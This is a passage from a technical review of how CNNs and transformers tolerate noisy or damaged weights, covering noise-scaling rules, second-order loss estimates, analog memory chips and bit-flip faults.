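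The simplest case, which *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses as an illustration, is a network with one hidden unit and the output v · max(0, ux). Here are two versions of it, both with the input x = 1:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights u and v | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Output without noise | 1 | 1 |
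| Standard deviation of the output, σ = 0.1 on both weights | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation of the output, noise of 10% of each weight | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With σ = 0.1, the noise in network B is 1% of u but 100% of v. If the label changes when the output falls below 0.5, the noise changes the label in 31% of draws for B and in fewer than one in 10,000 for A. When the noise is instead scaled to 10% of each weight, the two networks are equally robust.

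Multiplying all the weights and biases of one layer by 10 and dividing the weights of the next layer by 10 has the same effect in a large network. Transformers can be rescaled in a similar way. Their MLPs usually use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU for which this scaling rule doesn't hold, but attention computes each score by multiplying a query vector and a key vector. Making the query weights ten times larger and the key weights ten times smaller leaves every score unchanged.

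### Layers followed by normalisation

If normalisation follows a layer, the scale of its weights is even more arbitrary. Multiplying the weights by 10 multiplies both the layer's output and the spread of that output by 10. Normalisation divides the output by its spread, so the factor cancels and the next layer doesn't have to change. (With batch normalisation, the stored averages must also be rescaled to match.) Noise with σ = 0.01 is 20% of the weights' standard deviation if that is 0.05, but only 2% in an equivalent layer where it is 0.5.

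Networks can exploit this freedom when they train with noise of a fixed size. *Walking Noise* (Borras, Klein and Fröning, 2022) added Gaussian noise to the output of one layer at a time during training and testing, and measured the σ at which accuracy was halfway between its maximum and chance. Training made the networks more robust to a given σ largely by enlarging the weights, which made the noise relatively smaller. In LeNet-5, a small CNN, with batch normalisation, the average weights in the five trainable layers were 13 to 51 times as large as in networks whose weights could not exceed 1. Without batch normalisation, the ratio was only 0.6 to 1.7.

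*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same line of experiments differently, reporting that batch normalisation counteracts weight growth and often lowers robustness. The results with noise in every layer fit neither account completely. Batch normalisation lowered the midpoint noise level of a fully connected network on all five datasets, but raised it for LeNet-5 on all four datasets where Borras and colleagues tested it. The location of the noise probably matters. Larger weights help if the noise enters directly after a trainable layer, and the normalisation that follows removes the extra scale. If the noise enters after the normalisation, larger weights in the preceding layer make no difference.

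Noise in a layer's output also differs from noise in its weights. If a unit has inputs xᵢ and independent weight errors εᵢ with standard deviation σ, its output error is ε₁x₁ + ε₂x₂ + …. This error has standard deviation σ‖x‖, so it grows with the inputs. A CNN applies the same noisy filter at every position, so the errors at different positions are correlated. The independent output noise in *Walking Noise* does not grow with the inputs and is not correlated across positions.

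Many accelerators merge batch normalisation into the preceding layer before storing the weights, and *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* (2021) simulates this. Merging multiplies each filter's weights by γ/s, where γ is a learned scale and s is the stored spread of the filter's output. Since s grows with the weights, this removes the arbitrary scale that normalisation introduced, but it is still possible to multiply the weights before a ReLU by a positive constant and divide those after it by the same constant without changing the network's output. Merging can also change which weight in a layer is largest, so experimenters who scale noise to the largest weight should state whether they merged first.

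### Four scaling rules

In the table, n is a standard normal draw for each weight w, and k is the stated noise level.

| Scaling | Noisy weight |
|---|---|
| Relative to the layer's standard deviation | w + kn × (standard deviation of the layer's weights) |
| Relative to the largest weight | w + kn × (largest absolute weight in the filter or layer) |
| Multiplicative | w(1 + kn) |
| Lognormal | w · e^(kn) |

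Rescaling a whole layer doesn't change the effect of any of the four kinds of noise, but rescaling a single unit can change the effect of some. Suppose a layer has 100 filters with weights of similar size, and one filter becomes ten times larger while the next layer compensates. The layer's standard deviation rises by 41%, so noise scaled to it also rises by 41% in the other 99 filters, although the network still computes the same function. Scaling noise to the largest weight in each filter avoids this problem within the layer, but the compensation can still change the largest weights in the next layer. Only multiplicative and lognormal noise are unaffected in every case, because the error in each weight depends on that weight alone.

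The percentages are not interchangeable either. Cheney and colleagues list the size of the weights in every layer of AlexNet, which gives these conversions:

| AlexNet layer | Standard deviation of weights | Largest absolute weight | σ = 0.01, as a share of the standard deviation | 1% of the largest weight, as a share of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.0559 | 0.421 | 18% | 7.5% |
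| Third convolution | 0.0182 | 0.606 | 55% | 33% |
| First fully connected layer | 0.00229 | 0.0264 | 437% | 12% |

Noise with a fixed σ of 0.01 is mild in the first convolution but overwhelming in the fully connected layer. In the third convolution, noise scaled to 1% of the largest weight is 33 times as strong as noise scaled to 1% of the weights' standard deviation. Multiplicative noise of 1% has about the same RMS size as noise scaled to 1% of the standard deviation when the average weight is close to zero, as it is here.

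Cheney and colleagues scaled their Gaussian noise to each layer's standard deviation and added it to one layer at a time, treating weights and biases separately. In a pretrained AlexNet with a top-5 accuracy of 79.1%, noise as large as the weights reduced accuracy by less than 6% when added to any layer after the second convolution, but the first layers were much more fragile. VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN, showed a broadly similar pattern, except that its second convolution was unusually robust. The same relative noise therefore harms some layers more than others, so using a single noise level for a whole network mostly tests its most fragile layers.

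Setting weights to zero, an extreme form of multiplicative noise, gave a similar ranking of layers. AlexNet's accuracy was 26.9% after half the weights were removed from the first convolutional layer, 60.7% for the second and at least 70.8% for each of the last three. In all but one comparison, removing whole filters did more damage than removing the same share of weights at random, which suggests that clustered errors do more harm than scattered ones, as with correlated pixel noise.

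Scaling noise to the largest weight has a physical basis. Joshi and colleagues map the largest weight in each layer to the highest conductance a device can have, so an error equal to a fixed fraction of that conductance becomes a fixed fraction of the largest weight. In other devices the error grows with the conductance, so the noise is closer to multiplicative. *On the Accuracy of Analog Neural Network Inference Accelerators* models both fixed-size and proportional errors and notes that real devices often fall between the two. The difference matters because most weights are close to zero, so proportional errors are negligible for most of them, while fixed-size errors add up over all of them.

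*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg et al., 2026) scales the noise by the largest weight in each filter, but its formula is ambiguous. The paper gives the noise as N(0, max|w| σ²), where the second entry is a variance, so the standard deviation is literally σ√max|w|. At σ = 0.05, this standard deviation would be 10% of the largest weight in a filter where that weight is 0.25, but 50% where it is 0.01. However, the text describes the noise as a fixed fraction of the weight magnitude that rescaling cannot reduce, which is true only if the standard deviation is σ · max|w|. One of the paper's experiments, described below, also supports this reading.

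For multiplicative noise, *An All-Memristor Deep Spiking Neural Computing System* (2017) reports losses of about 0.5% at a noise level of 10% and 4.5% at 20%. These figures are for a spiking network, which communicates in brief pulses, so they may not carry over to an ordinary CNN.

*CorrectNet* (2022) uses lognormal noise to model resistive memory. Resistance errors do follow a lognormal distribution in some devices, according to *Nonideality-Aware Training for Accurate and Robust Low-Power Memristive Neural Networks* (2021), which uses standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.5 for the logarithm of resistance. At 0.05, lognormal noise is nearly identical to multiplicative Gaussian noise. At 0.5, lognormal noise enlarges the weights by 13% on average and never changes their sign, while multiplicative Gaussian noise leaves the average unchanged and reverses the sign of 2.3% of them. The 13% growth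 is harmless in a ReLU network without biases, because it multiplies all the class scores by the same factor. With batch normalisation, the stored averages would no longer match the activations.

Neither kind of noise changes a weight of exactly zero. This can be unrealistic, because many chips store a weight as the difference between two conductances. A zero weight is then the difference between two equal values, each with its own error.

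### Why small noise acts through its variance

The effect of weak noise on a network's loss, the quantity that training minimises, follows from a second-order expansion. Let L(w) be the loss, g its gradient and H its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian. For a small change ε in the weights,

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε.

If the noise has mean zero, the term gᵀε averages to zero. The last term is half the sum of Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ over all pairs of weights. If the errors are independent with variance σ², the average of εᵢεⱼ is σ² when i = j and zero otherwise. Only the diagonal of H remains, and its sum is the trace, so

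expected rise in loss ≈ (σ²/2) · tr(H).

The result does not depend on the shape of the noise distribution. If each weight has its own noise variance σᵢ², as under relative scaling, the result is half the sum of σᵢ²Hᵢᵢ.

The trace depends on the scale of the weights as well as on the function a network computes. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) makes this criticism of Hessian-based measures in general. Networks A and B compute the same function, but with the loss ½(output − 1)², tr(H) = v² + u² is 2 for A and 100.01 for B. With σ = 0.1, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.010 for A and 0.500 for B, and the exact values agree to three decimal places. Relative noise removes this dependence on scale, because multiplying a weight by 10 multiplies σᵢ² by 100 and divides Hᵢᵢ by 100.

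Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, tested the formula (σ²/2) · tr(H) on fine-tuned networks in three settings. It predicted the rise in loss, averaged over 100 draws of Gaussian noise, with an error of less than 3%. The range of σ² had to differ between architectures because their weights had different scales.

They also trained a ResNet-34 with several shapes of weight noise. When tested without noise on photographs of aircraft, it reached 60.4% accuracy after training with Gaussian noise, 60.3% with Laplace or uniform noise, and 11.3% with binomial noise. Binomial noise has a positive mean unless the experimenter subtracts it, so it may have violated the zero-mean condition.

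The expansion can fail in several ways:

- The noise may be too strong for the higher-order terms to be negligible. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (2022) bounds the remainder, but its proof requires smooth activation functions, and ReLU has a kink at zero.
- The errors may have a nonzero mean, for example because all the conductances drift downwards. The term gᵀε then remains, and it can be large on test images even if training has made the gradient small on training images.
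- The errors may be related to each other, in which case the off-diagonal entries of H matter as well.
- Accuracy is not loss. The loss can rise for a while before any label changes, and it can keep rising after accuracy has reached chance.

The shape of the noise distribution may matter little even where the expansion is no longer accurate. For symmetric noise, the next term involves averages of products of four weight errors. The averages that combine two different weights depend only on σ, and they vastly outnumber those that involve a single weight, which also depend on how heavy the tails are. The central limit theorem also supports this, because each unit sums the errors of many weights.

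### Gaussian and Laplace noise in a ResNet-18

Jacobson and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and averaged accuracy over three trained networks and ten draws of noise. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 79.3% without noise to 77.2%, 72.0%, 56.2% and 47.1% at σ = 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07. If the loss of accuracy grew with σ², as the small-noise formula predicts, the 2.1 points lost at 0.02 would become 4.7, 12.9 and 25.4 points at the higher levels. The measured losses were 7.4, 23.1 and 32.2 points, so extrapolating from σ = 0.02 with the formula underestimates the loss at all three.

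They then repeated the test with Laplace noise of scale b · max|w|. Laplace noise has a standard deviation √2 times its scale, so it should be compared with Gaussian noise at σ = b√2. Accuracy is in percent, and the Gaussian figures are linear interpolations between the published noise levels.

| Laplace b | Matching σ | Ordinary training: Laplace | Ordinary training: Gaussian | Trained with σ = 0.05: Laplace | Trained with σ = 0.05: Gaussian |
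|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 78.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.028 | 73.4 | 72.9 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.042 | 59.7 | 62.2 | 73.5 | 72.6 |
| 0.04 | 0.057 | 54.1 | 53.2 | 67.4 | 65.9 |

The two shapes differ by at most 2.5 points, and under ordinary training neither is consistently worse. This is good evidence that shape hardly matters here, even when the noise is strong enough to lower accuracy by 25 points. Without the factor of √2, heavy tails would have wrongly appeared to have a large effect, because Laplace noise at b = 0.03 gives 59.7% and Gaussian noise at σ = 0.03 gives 72.0%.

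The close match between the Gaussian and Laplace results also suggests that the ambiguous formula makes the Gaussian standard deviation proportional to max|w|, as the Laplace scale explicitly is. If the standard deviation had been proportional to √max|w| instead, the Gaussian noise would have been much stronger in every filter whose largest weight is well below 1, and the results would not agree so closely.

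All these results are somewhat optimistic because Jacobson and colleagues kept the training epoch with the highest test accuracy under noise for each network. With ordinary training, that accuracy peaks and then declines while clean accuracy is still improving, so a network trained to the end would probably lose more accuracy to noise.

### Training with more noise than the test

Earlier work on analog hardware generally assumed that the noise in training should match the noise expected in use. Jacobson and colleagues found that somewhat more is better:

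| Test σ | Accuracy with equal training σ | Best accuracy | Training σ for best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 77.64% | 77.65% | 0.05 |
| 0.03 | 75.82% | 76.26% | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 70.43% | 71.04% | 0.06 |
| 0.07 | 59.39% | 61.36% | 0.08 |

The gains on CIFAR-100 are small, and the first is effectively zero. The evidence from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, is stronger. At a test σ of 0.05, networks trained with σ = 0.05 had 48.5% accuracy and those trained with σ = 0.08 had 54.3%. On the training images, the networks trained with σ = 0.05 did better, with 78.8% accuracy against 68.5%. The stronger noise made the training images harder to fit but reduced overfitting, which agrees with a theoretical bound in the same paper. However, extra noise is harmful when the hardware turns out to be accurate. Training with σ = 0.08 lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.3% to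 77.1%.

A second training method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), perturbs the weights in the direction that raises the loss most. It scored higher than training with random noise at a test σ of 0.02 (79.1% against 77.7%) but lower at 0.07 (53.6% against 61.4%).

The results carried over to simulated hardware, where the error depends on the weight in a more complicated way than under any of the four rules. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training kept its full accuracy on a type of flash memory but fell to 65.6% on resistive memory, where the total error was ten times as large. Training with σ = 0.05 raised accuracy on resistive memory to 74.0%.

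### Other networks and other tasks

For other architectures, Jacobson and colleagues report only networks trained with noise or with SAM. These are the noise-trained ones on CIFAR-100:

| Network | Accuracy at σ = 0.02 | Accuracy at σ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 72.7% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 77.7% | 61.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-50 (with simpler blocks than usual) | 79.8% | 64.9% |
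| Wide ResNet, 16 layers, width 5 | 79.4% | 59.1% |
| Wide ResNet, 16 layers, width 10 | 81.1% | 66.2% |
| Wide ResNet, 16 layers, width 15 | 81.2% | 64.6% |

Networks with more noisy layers did not lose more accuracy. ResNet-9 was the least accurate at both noise levels, and the gap between it and ResNet-50 widened from 7 to 14 points. In *CorrectNet*, by contrast, VGG-16 lost accuracy faster than the much shallower LeNet-5 under lognormal noise, but those two networks differ in far more than depth. The rows above are not degradation curves because, at least for ResNet-18, the two figures come from networks trained with different amounts of noise. Every network in the table is a CNN, so the results don't show how a ViT would compare.

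Task difficulty also affects how much a given noise level harms a network. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, trained small fully connected networks to tell two classes of images apart, then added uniform noise between −a and a to every weight. On handwritten digits, the easy task was 0 against 7 and the hard one 7 against 9. Across 100 training runs per task, the easy-task networks were substantially more robust. Easy-task networks were also more robust in a similar comparison using images of clothing.

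Because a is an absolute noise strength, differences in weight size could have produced this result. They didn't for the digits, since the easy-task networks had smaller weights and so received more noise relative to their weights. For the clothing, the easy-task networks had larger weights, so their advantage may come partly from weight size.

In the same study, noise sometimes improved accuracy. Jankowski and colleagues replaced each weight with its sign, +1 or −1, which reduced the hard-task networks' accuracy to near chance. Adding moderate noise before this step raised their accuracy, while noise far below the weights' standard deviation had no effect and noise far above it was destructive. Reversing the signs of only the smallest weights also helped, so the noise probably worked by scrambling the signs of weights close to zero, which carried little information.

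### Why bit flips need their own scale

Variance is not a useful measure of noise when a single error can be extremely large, as it can with bit flips. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. A weight of 0.05 is stored as 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, with the exponent −5 written as 122 because the format adds 127. Flipping the top exponent bit changes 122 to 250, so the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹²³, or about 1.7 × 10³⁷. Flipping the sign bit instead changes 0.05 to −0.05, and flipping the last fraction bit changes it by less than four billionths.

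If every bit flips with a probability of one in a billion, the RMS change in this weight is about 5 × 10³², although the weight almost always stays exactly the same. In a network with 25 million such weights, about 97.5% of draws contain no flip of a top exponent bit. The other 2.5% account for nearly all the variance, and the second-order formula would predict an absurdly large rise in loss. Rescaling the weights doesn't help, since the flip multiplies any ordinary weight below 1 by 2¹²⁸.

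The bit error rate is a better measure of severity because it gives the probability of damage without averaging over its size. It has to be reported with the number format, however, because the same rate can be harmless in one format and fatal in another, even when both store the same network. In an 8-bit integer format that covers the range from −w_max to w_max, a single flip changes a weight by at most about w_max. Adding up the squared changes for all eight bits gives an RMS change of about 1.16 · w_max · √p at bit error rate p, or 3.7% of w_max when p is 0.1%. The top bit accounts for three-quarters of the squared change. *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) likewise finds that errors in the most significant bits of the weights reduced accuracy far more than errors in the least significant bits.

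## Do the two families differ in their tolerance of damaged weights?

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether CNNs or transformers tolerate damaged weights better. In the closest direct comparison under Gaussian errors, a transformer failed at a much lower error level than a CNN of similar size. In a study of random bit flips, transformers tolerated more errors than CNNs, but the flips affected the networks' arithmetic, not the stored weights. Differences in training could explain either result, and other experiments found large differences among transformers.

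### Gaussian errors in memory cells

Few studies seem to have compared the two families under continuous weight noise. The closest is *NeuroSim V1.5* (Read, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which simulates ResNet-50 and Swin-T, the "tiny" version of Swin, running on a chip with resistive memory. Both networks have about 25 million weights and classify ImageNet pictures. The simulated chip stores each 8-bit weight in eight one-bit memory cells. A cell conducts well if it holds a 1 and poorly if it holds a 0, and each cell's conductance has its own Gaussian error.

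Swin-T's accuracy fell to 0% with errors of 2% in the well-conducting cells and 4% in the others. On the same hardware, ResNet-50 didn't lose much accuracy until the error in the well-conducting cells reached 5%.

The errors are Gaussian, but the way the chip reads its memory changes their effect. The chip feeds in each input one bit at a time, so the current from a column of 128 cells represents the number of cells where the input bit and the stored bit are both 1. A converter then rounds the current to the nearest whole count, which removes errors smaller than half a count and turns larger ones into errors of at least one full count.

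If m cells conduct and each has an independent error of 2%, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.02√m counts. For 32 cells this is 0.11, and the converter gives a wrong count about once in 100,000 readings. For 128 cells it is 0.23, and 2.7% of readings are wrong. These figures ignore the small current from cells that hold a 0. A network whose columns produce high counts is therefore misread far more often on the same cells.

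Read and colleagues found that Swin-T's counts were higher than ResNet-50's on average. They attribute this partly to Swin-T's larger weights and partly to the activation functions. ResNet-50's ReLU sets many features to exactly zero, so they add nothing to the count, whereas Swin-T's GELU leaves most features nonzero. When the chip read only 32 rows of cells at once, Swin-T came close to its original accuracy at the same noise level. For Swin-T to match ResNet-50's tolerance of stronger noise, the chip had to read eight rows at a time, which made it slower.

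This is good evidence that Swin-T needs a more careful readout than ResNet-50 on this kind of chip. It is weaker evidence of how the two would compare with Gaussian noise added to their weights in software, because no converter would then remove small errors and enlarge others.

Read and colleagues also tested both networks with output errors from circuit simulations or measurements of four chip designs. ResNet-50 kept high accuracy on two of the designs and Swin-T on only one. The comparison still covers only one CNN and one transformer, and Read and colleagues do not report matching their training.

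### Large weights and analog scale

A network's tolerance of analog errors also depends on how the chip represents the weights. In *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, Karfakis and Gupta simulated a ViT-B/16 on resistive memory with 6-bit output converters. A day after programming, its accuracy had fallen from 84.5% to 37.4%.

Much of the loss comes from a few large weights. The largest weight in each memory array sets the scale of the errors, so one unusually large weight increases the error in every other weight in the array.

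Karfakis and Gupta reduce this error without retraining. A layer computes Wx, where W is its matrix of weights and x its input. For any rotation matrix R,

Wx = Rᵀ(RW)x,

so the chip can store RW and let a digital circuit undo the rotation afterwards. Each stored weight is then a mixture of several original ones, which spreads out the large values. Rotating both the inputs and the outputs reduced the ratio of the largest weight to the RMS weight by a factor of 2.5 in a typical ViT-B/16 layer. Together with subtracting each input's average value, the rotations restored accuracy to 82.9%.

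In exact arithmetic, the rotated network computes the same function as the original. Most of the ViT's apparent fragility on this chip therefore came from the form in which the chip stored and read the layers. Some of the improvement came from smaller rounding errors in the converters rather than greater tolerance of weight errors.

The difference between the two families also became small. With 6-bit or 8-bit output converters, all the CNNs and ViTs that Karfakis and Gupta tested with their method came within 4.2 points of their original accuracy. With only 4 bits for both inputs and outputs, ViT-B/16 lost about 10 points and ResNet-50 about 15. These two models differ in size and pretraining data, so this isn't clear evidence that transformers are more tolerant either.

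The unmodified ViT's accuracy depends heavily on the noise level. Five days after programming, with 8-bit converters, its accuracy was 24.8%, but at half the noise it was close to its original value. Many definitions of "5% noise" differ by more than a factor of two, so two laboratories could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### Transformers that read text

Rasch and colleagues concluded that CNNs are typically much less robust on analog hardware than other networks, which seems to contradict Read and colleagues. They compared six CNNs, three recurrent networks (which process a sequence one step at a time) and two transformers. However, the transformers were the language models BERT and ALBERT. Their task was to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning, and this two-way choice is very different from choosing among 1,000 ImageNet classes.

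The two transformers also had opposite results. The table gives the percentage error of selected networks that had not been retrained for the chip:

| Network | Type | Original error | After one hour | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CNN | 30.5 | 47.9 | 55.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | CNN | 25.6 | 47.4 | 59.8 |
| BERT | transformer | 14.6 | 16.0 | 18.4 |
| ALBERT | transformer | 15.1 | 31.5 | 31.6 |
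| Word prediction | recurrent | 72.9 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

ALBERT's result is worse than it looks, because about 68% of the sentence pairs in this task's validation set have the same meaning. A program that always answers "yes" therefore has an error of about 31.6%, so ALBERT had probably stopped distinguishing between sentences within an hour. Rasch and colleagues still report a normalised accuracy of 67.8%, although this measure should be 0% for a network that guesses.

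BERT and ALBERT perform the same number of operations on each input, but BERT has 108 million weights and ALBERT has only 12 million, because ALBERT uses one set of weights for all 12 of its layers. Sharing weights may be why ALBERT failed. If every layer adds the same error in the same direction, the total after 12 layers is 12 times the error of one layer, compared with √12, or about 3.5, times for independent errors of the same size.

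### Bit flips in arithmetic

*Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two ResNets with four vision transformers under random bit flips. The flips occurred in the results of multiplications and additions, so the weights in memory were undamaged. All the networks used 8-bit integers and were tested on 10,000 ImageNet images.

ResNet-18 began to lose accuracy at a bit error rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Swin-T and CaiT-XXS-24, a small ViT with separate layers for the class token, kept their accuracy up to about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Above these rates, accuracy also fell more steeply in the ResNets than in the transformers.

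Xue and colleagues do not report matching the networks' sizes or numbers of operations. ResNet-18 performs about 3.4 billion multiplications and additions per picture, and Swin-T about 9 billion, so Swin-T has about 2.6 times as many bit flips at the same bit error rate. When each network is at its own threshold, Swin-T has about eight times as many.

The difference in operation counts therefore makes the transformer's per-flip advantage look smaller than it is. ResNet-50, with 7.9 billion operations, would be a fairer match for Swin-T, but Xue and colleagues give a numerical threshold only for ResNet-18.

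The results don't necessarily conflict with those of Read and colleagues, because the damage is different. A flip in the result of one multiplication affects only that calculation for one picture, whereas an error in a stored weight affects every picture and every position where the network uses that weight. A network could therefore tolerate isolated errors in its arithmetic and still be sensitive to small errors in all its weights.

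### Bit flips in stored weights

In *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults*, Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues (2025) flipped bits in stored weights. They tested tiny, small and base versions of ViT, DeiT and Swin on CIFAR-10, but no CNNs. The accuracy of the Swin models fell more abruptly than that of the ViT and DeiT models.

Baradaran and colleagues suggest that something in Swin's design is responsible, but they don't identify what. Swin is a poor stand-in for transformers in general, yet Swin-T was the only transformer in the comparison by Read and colleagues. A plain ViT or a DeiT might have done better on the same chip, although tolerance of bit flips doesn't guarantee tolerance of Gaussian errors.

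The test was also milder than it appears, because Baradaran and colleagues never flipped the top exponent bit of the 32-bit floating-point weights. They left it out because flipping it often produces infinite or undefined values. That bit is 0 for any weight between −2 and 2. If it stays 0, the stored exponent cannot exceed 127, so the damaged weight also stays between −2 and 2. A weight of 0.05 can grow to 0.8 at most, whereas flipping the top bit would turn it into a number around 10³⁷. Accuracy fell sharply even without such flips.

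Bit flips harm an unprotected model mainly by making a few weights far too large, as the study's protection method shows. The method replaces the least important bit of each weight with a parity bit, which reveals whether an odd number of bits have flipped, and sets the weight to zero if the check fails. This kept the models reliable up to a bit error rate of about 10⁻⁵, and in some cases they tolerated an error rate about a thousand times as high as without protection. Setting a weight to zero does little damage because most weights are already close to zero.

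### More weights, more flips

Baradaran and colleagues also found that larger models were more vulnerable, and they attribute this to errors spreading through the network. A simpler explanation is that larger models contain more bits. With N weights of b bits each and a bit error rate p, the expected number of flips is

N × b × p.

The chance that at least one weight has a flip in one particular bit, such as the top exponent bit, is

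1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ 1 − e^(−Np),

which reaches 50% at p = 0.69/N. For 32-bit weights, this gives:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Expected flips at p = 10⁻⁸ | p for a 50% chance of a top-exponent flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-tiny | 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 8.2 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 28 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 | 98 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

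If a single flip of this kind ruined any network, ResNet-50 would tolerate a bit error rate 3.4 times as high as ViT-B/16 would, simply because it has fewer weights. DeiT-tiny would tolerate a rate 17 times as high as ViT-B/16 would, although both are transformers. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers cuts the number of flips to a quarter and removes the exponent bits, but the ratios between the models stay the same.

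A bit flip can also do less harm in a larger model. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *ALBERTA*, flipped single bits in the outputs of DeiT's layers, excluding flips that pushed a value outside its normal range. They estimate that a random flip changes the predicted label 0.98% of the time in DeiT-base and 2.49% of the time in the smaller DeiT-tiny.

But DeiT-base performs 13.9 times as many operations. If every operation is equally likely to go wrong, it would have 13.9 times as many faults per picture and about 5.5 times as many wrong labels (13.9 × 0.98 / 2.49), even though each fault is less likely to cause one. A similar effect could explain why the larger models did worse in Baradaran and colleagues' test, since DeiT-base has about 17 times as many weights as DeiT-tiny.

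Which of these figures to use depends on the decision. An engineer choosing a model for a particular memory chip should compare models at the same bit error rate, because a larger model will have more flipped bits on that chip. A researcher asking whether attention or convolution tolerates damage better should compare models of equal size, or at least give them equal numbers of flips.

The effect of continuous noise doesn't depend on the number of weights in the same way. If a unit's weights have mean zero and RMS size w, its output is typically about w‖x‖, where x is its input. Independent noise with standard deviation kw adds an error of kw‖x‖, so the ratio of error to output is about k, however many inputs the unit has. A wider network therefore isn't necessarily more vulnerable to relative weight noise, although a deeper one passes its features through more noisy layers.

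### The first and last layers

Noise in a CNN's weights does the most harm near the input, as Cheney and colleagues found for AlexNet. A ResNet uses each weight in its stem, the first convolutional layer, at 12,544 positions (112 × 112), and every later layer depends on the result. A ViT uses each weight in its patch embedding 196 times, once per patch. This doesn't prove that a ViT's first layer is more tolerant, because each of those 196 outputs covers a much larger part of the image.

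Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the early layers of CNNs were more resilient than later ones to errors in individual features. This differs from the finding for weight errors, but the two are compatible because one wrong feature in an early layer affects only a small region of the picture, while one wrong weight affects the whole feature map.

The last layer is fragile in both families. Liu and colleagues found that faults in DeiT's final layer, which turns the class token into class scores, were the most likely to change the label and caused close to half of all label changes. No later layer can dampen an error there. Faults in 22 of the 50 tested layers of DeiT-base never changed a label. Read and colleagues also found that the final layers of both ResNet-50 and Swin-T contributed disproportionately to the loss of accuracy.

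Many hardware studies avoid the problem by keeping these layers off the analog chip. Karfakis and Gupta run the input and output layers of every model digitally, and Rasch and colleagues do the same for their ImageNet CNNs. Their results therefore don't include the effect of analog noise on some of the most sensitive weights.

### Attention and normalisation

Attention could make a transformer more or less tolerant of errors. Errors in the query and key weights change the attention scores, which the softmax function then turns into attention weights between 0 and 1.

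Softmax limits the size of an error, but the error can still send attention to the wrong place. Suppose 196 patches have equal scores, so each gets 0.5% of the attention. An error that adds 2 to one patch's score raises its share to 3.7%, which hardly matters, but an error that adds 5 raises it to 43%.

The measurements are mixed too. In Swin-T, Read and colleagues found errors 1.25 times as large in the attention layers as in the others. But Xue and colleagues found that the MLPs were the most fragile part of a transformer and that attention was much less fragile, which they attribute mainly to softmax. They measured how much accuracy the network regained when one part was free of errors. This gain tends to be larger for parts with many operations because they receive more flips, so it doesn't show that an MLP is more sensitive to each flip.

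*ABNAT* (2026) argues that errors in a transformer's query, key and value weights build up from layer to layer, so that attention in the deeper layers drifts away from the relevant content. This is plausible, but each layer of a CNN also works from the noisy output of earlier layers, so the argument doesn't explain why transformers would do worse than CNNs.

Read and colleagues' measurements suggest that whether a model collapses depends more on the error in its worst layers than on the average across layers. They calculated each layer's relative error by dividing the RMS error in its output by the RMS size of the correct output. The average was 1.01 for ResNet-50 and 1.09 for Swin-T, too similar to explain why only Swin-T collapsed. But the standard deviation across layers was 0.16 for ResNet-50 and 0.36 for Swin-T, and the relative error in Swin-T's final layers reached 3.16.

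Batch normalisation is a weakness of CNNs on memory whose conductance drifts, because its stored averages no longer fit the drifted weights. One remedy, AdaBS, remeasures these averages on the chip. Karfakis and Gupta applied it to a ResNet-50 on phase-change memory, which drifts strongly. When they used AdaBS only once, a second after programming, accuracy was 7.2% five days later. When they repeated it just before the test, accuracy was only 5.2 points below that of their own method. A standard ViT uses layer normalisation, which has no stored averages to update.

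Training can also change how sensitive the layers are to faults. Liu and colleagues found that a fault in any given layer was more likely to change the original ViT's output than DeiT's. The two models have nearly the same architecture, and Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to distillation, in which DeiT learns partly from the predictions of another network.

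## Does robustness to one perturbation predict robustness to another?

Robustness to one perturbation predicts robustness to another well when both disturb a network's features in the same pattern, as Gaussian and impulse noise do, and poorly when the patterns differ. Robustness to Gaussian noise also roughly predicts robustness to worst-case perturbations if the decision boundary is nearly flat. Much less is known about whether a network that is robust to noisy images is also robust to noisy weights.

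### From one kind of pixel noise to another

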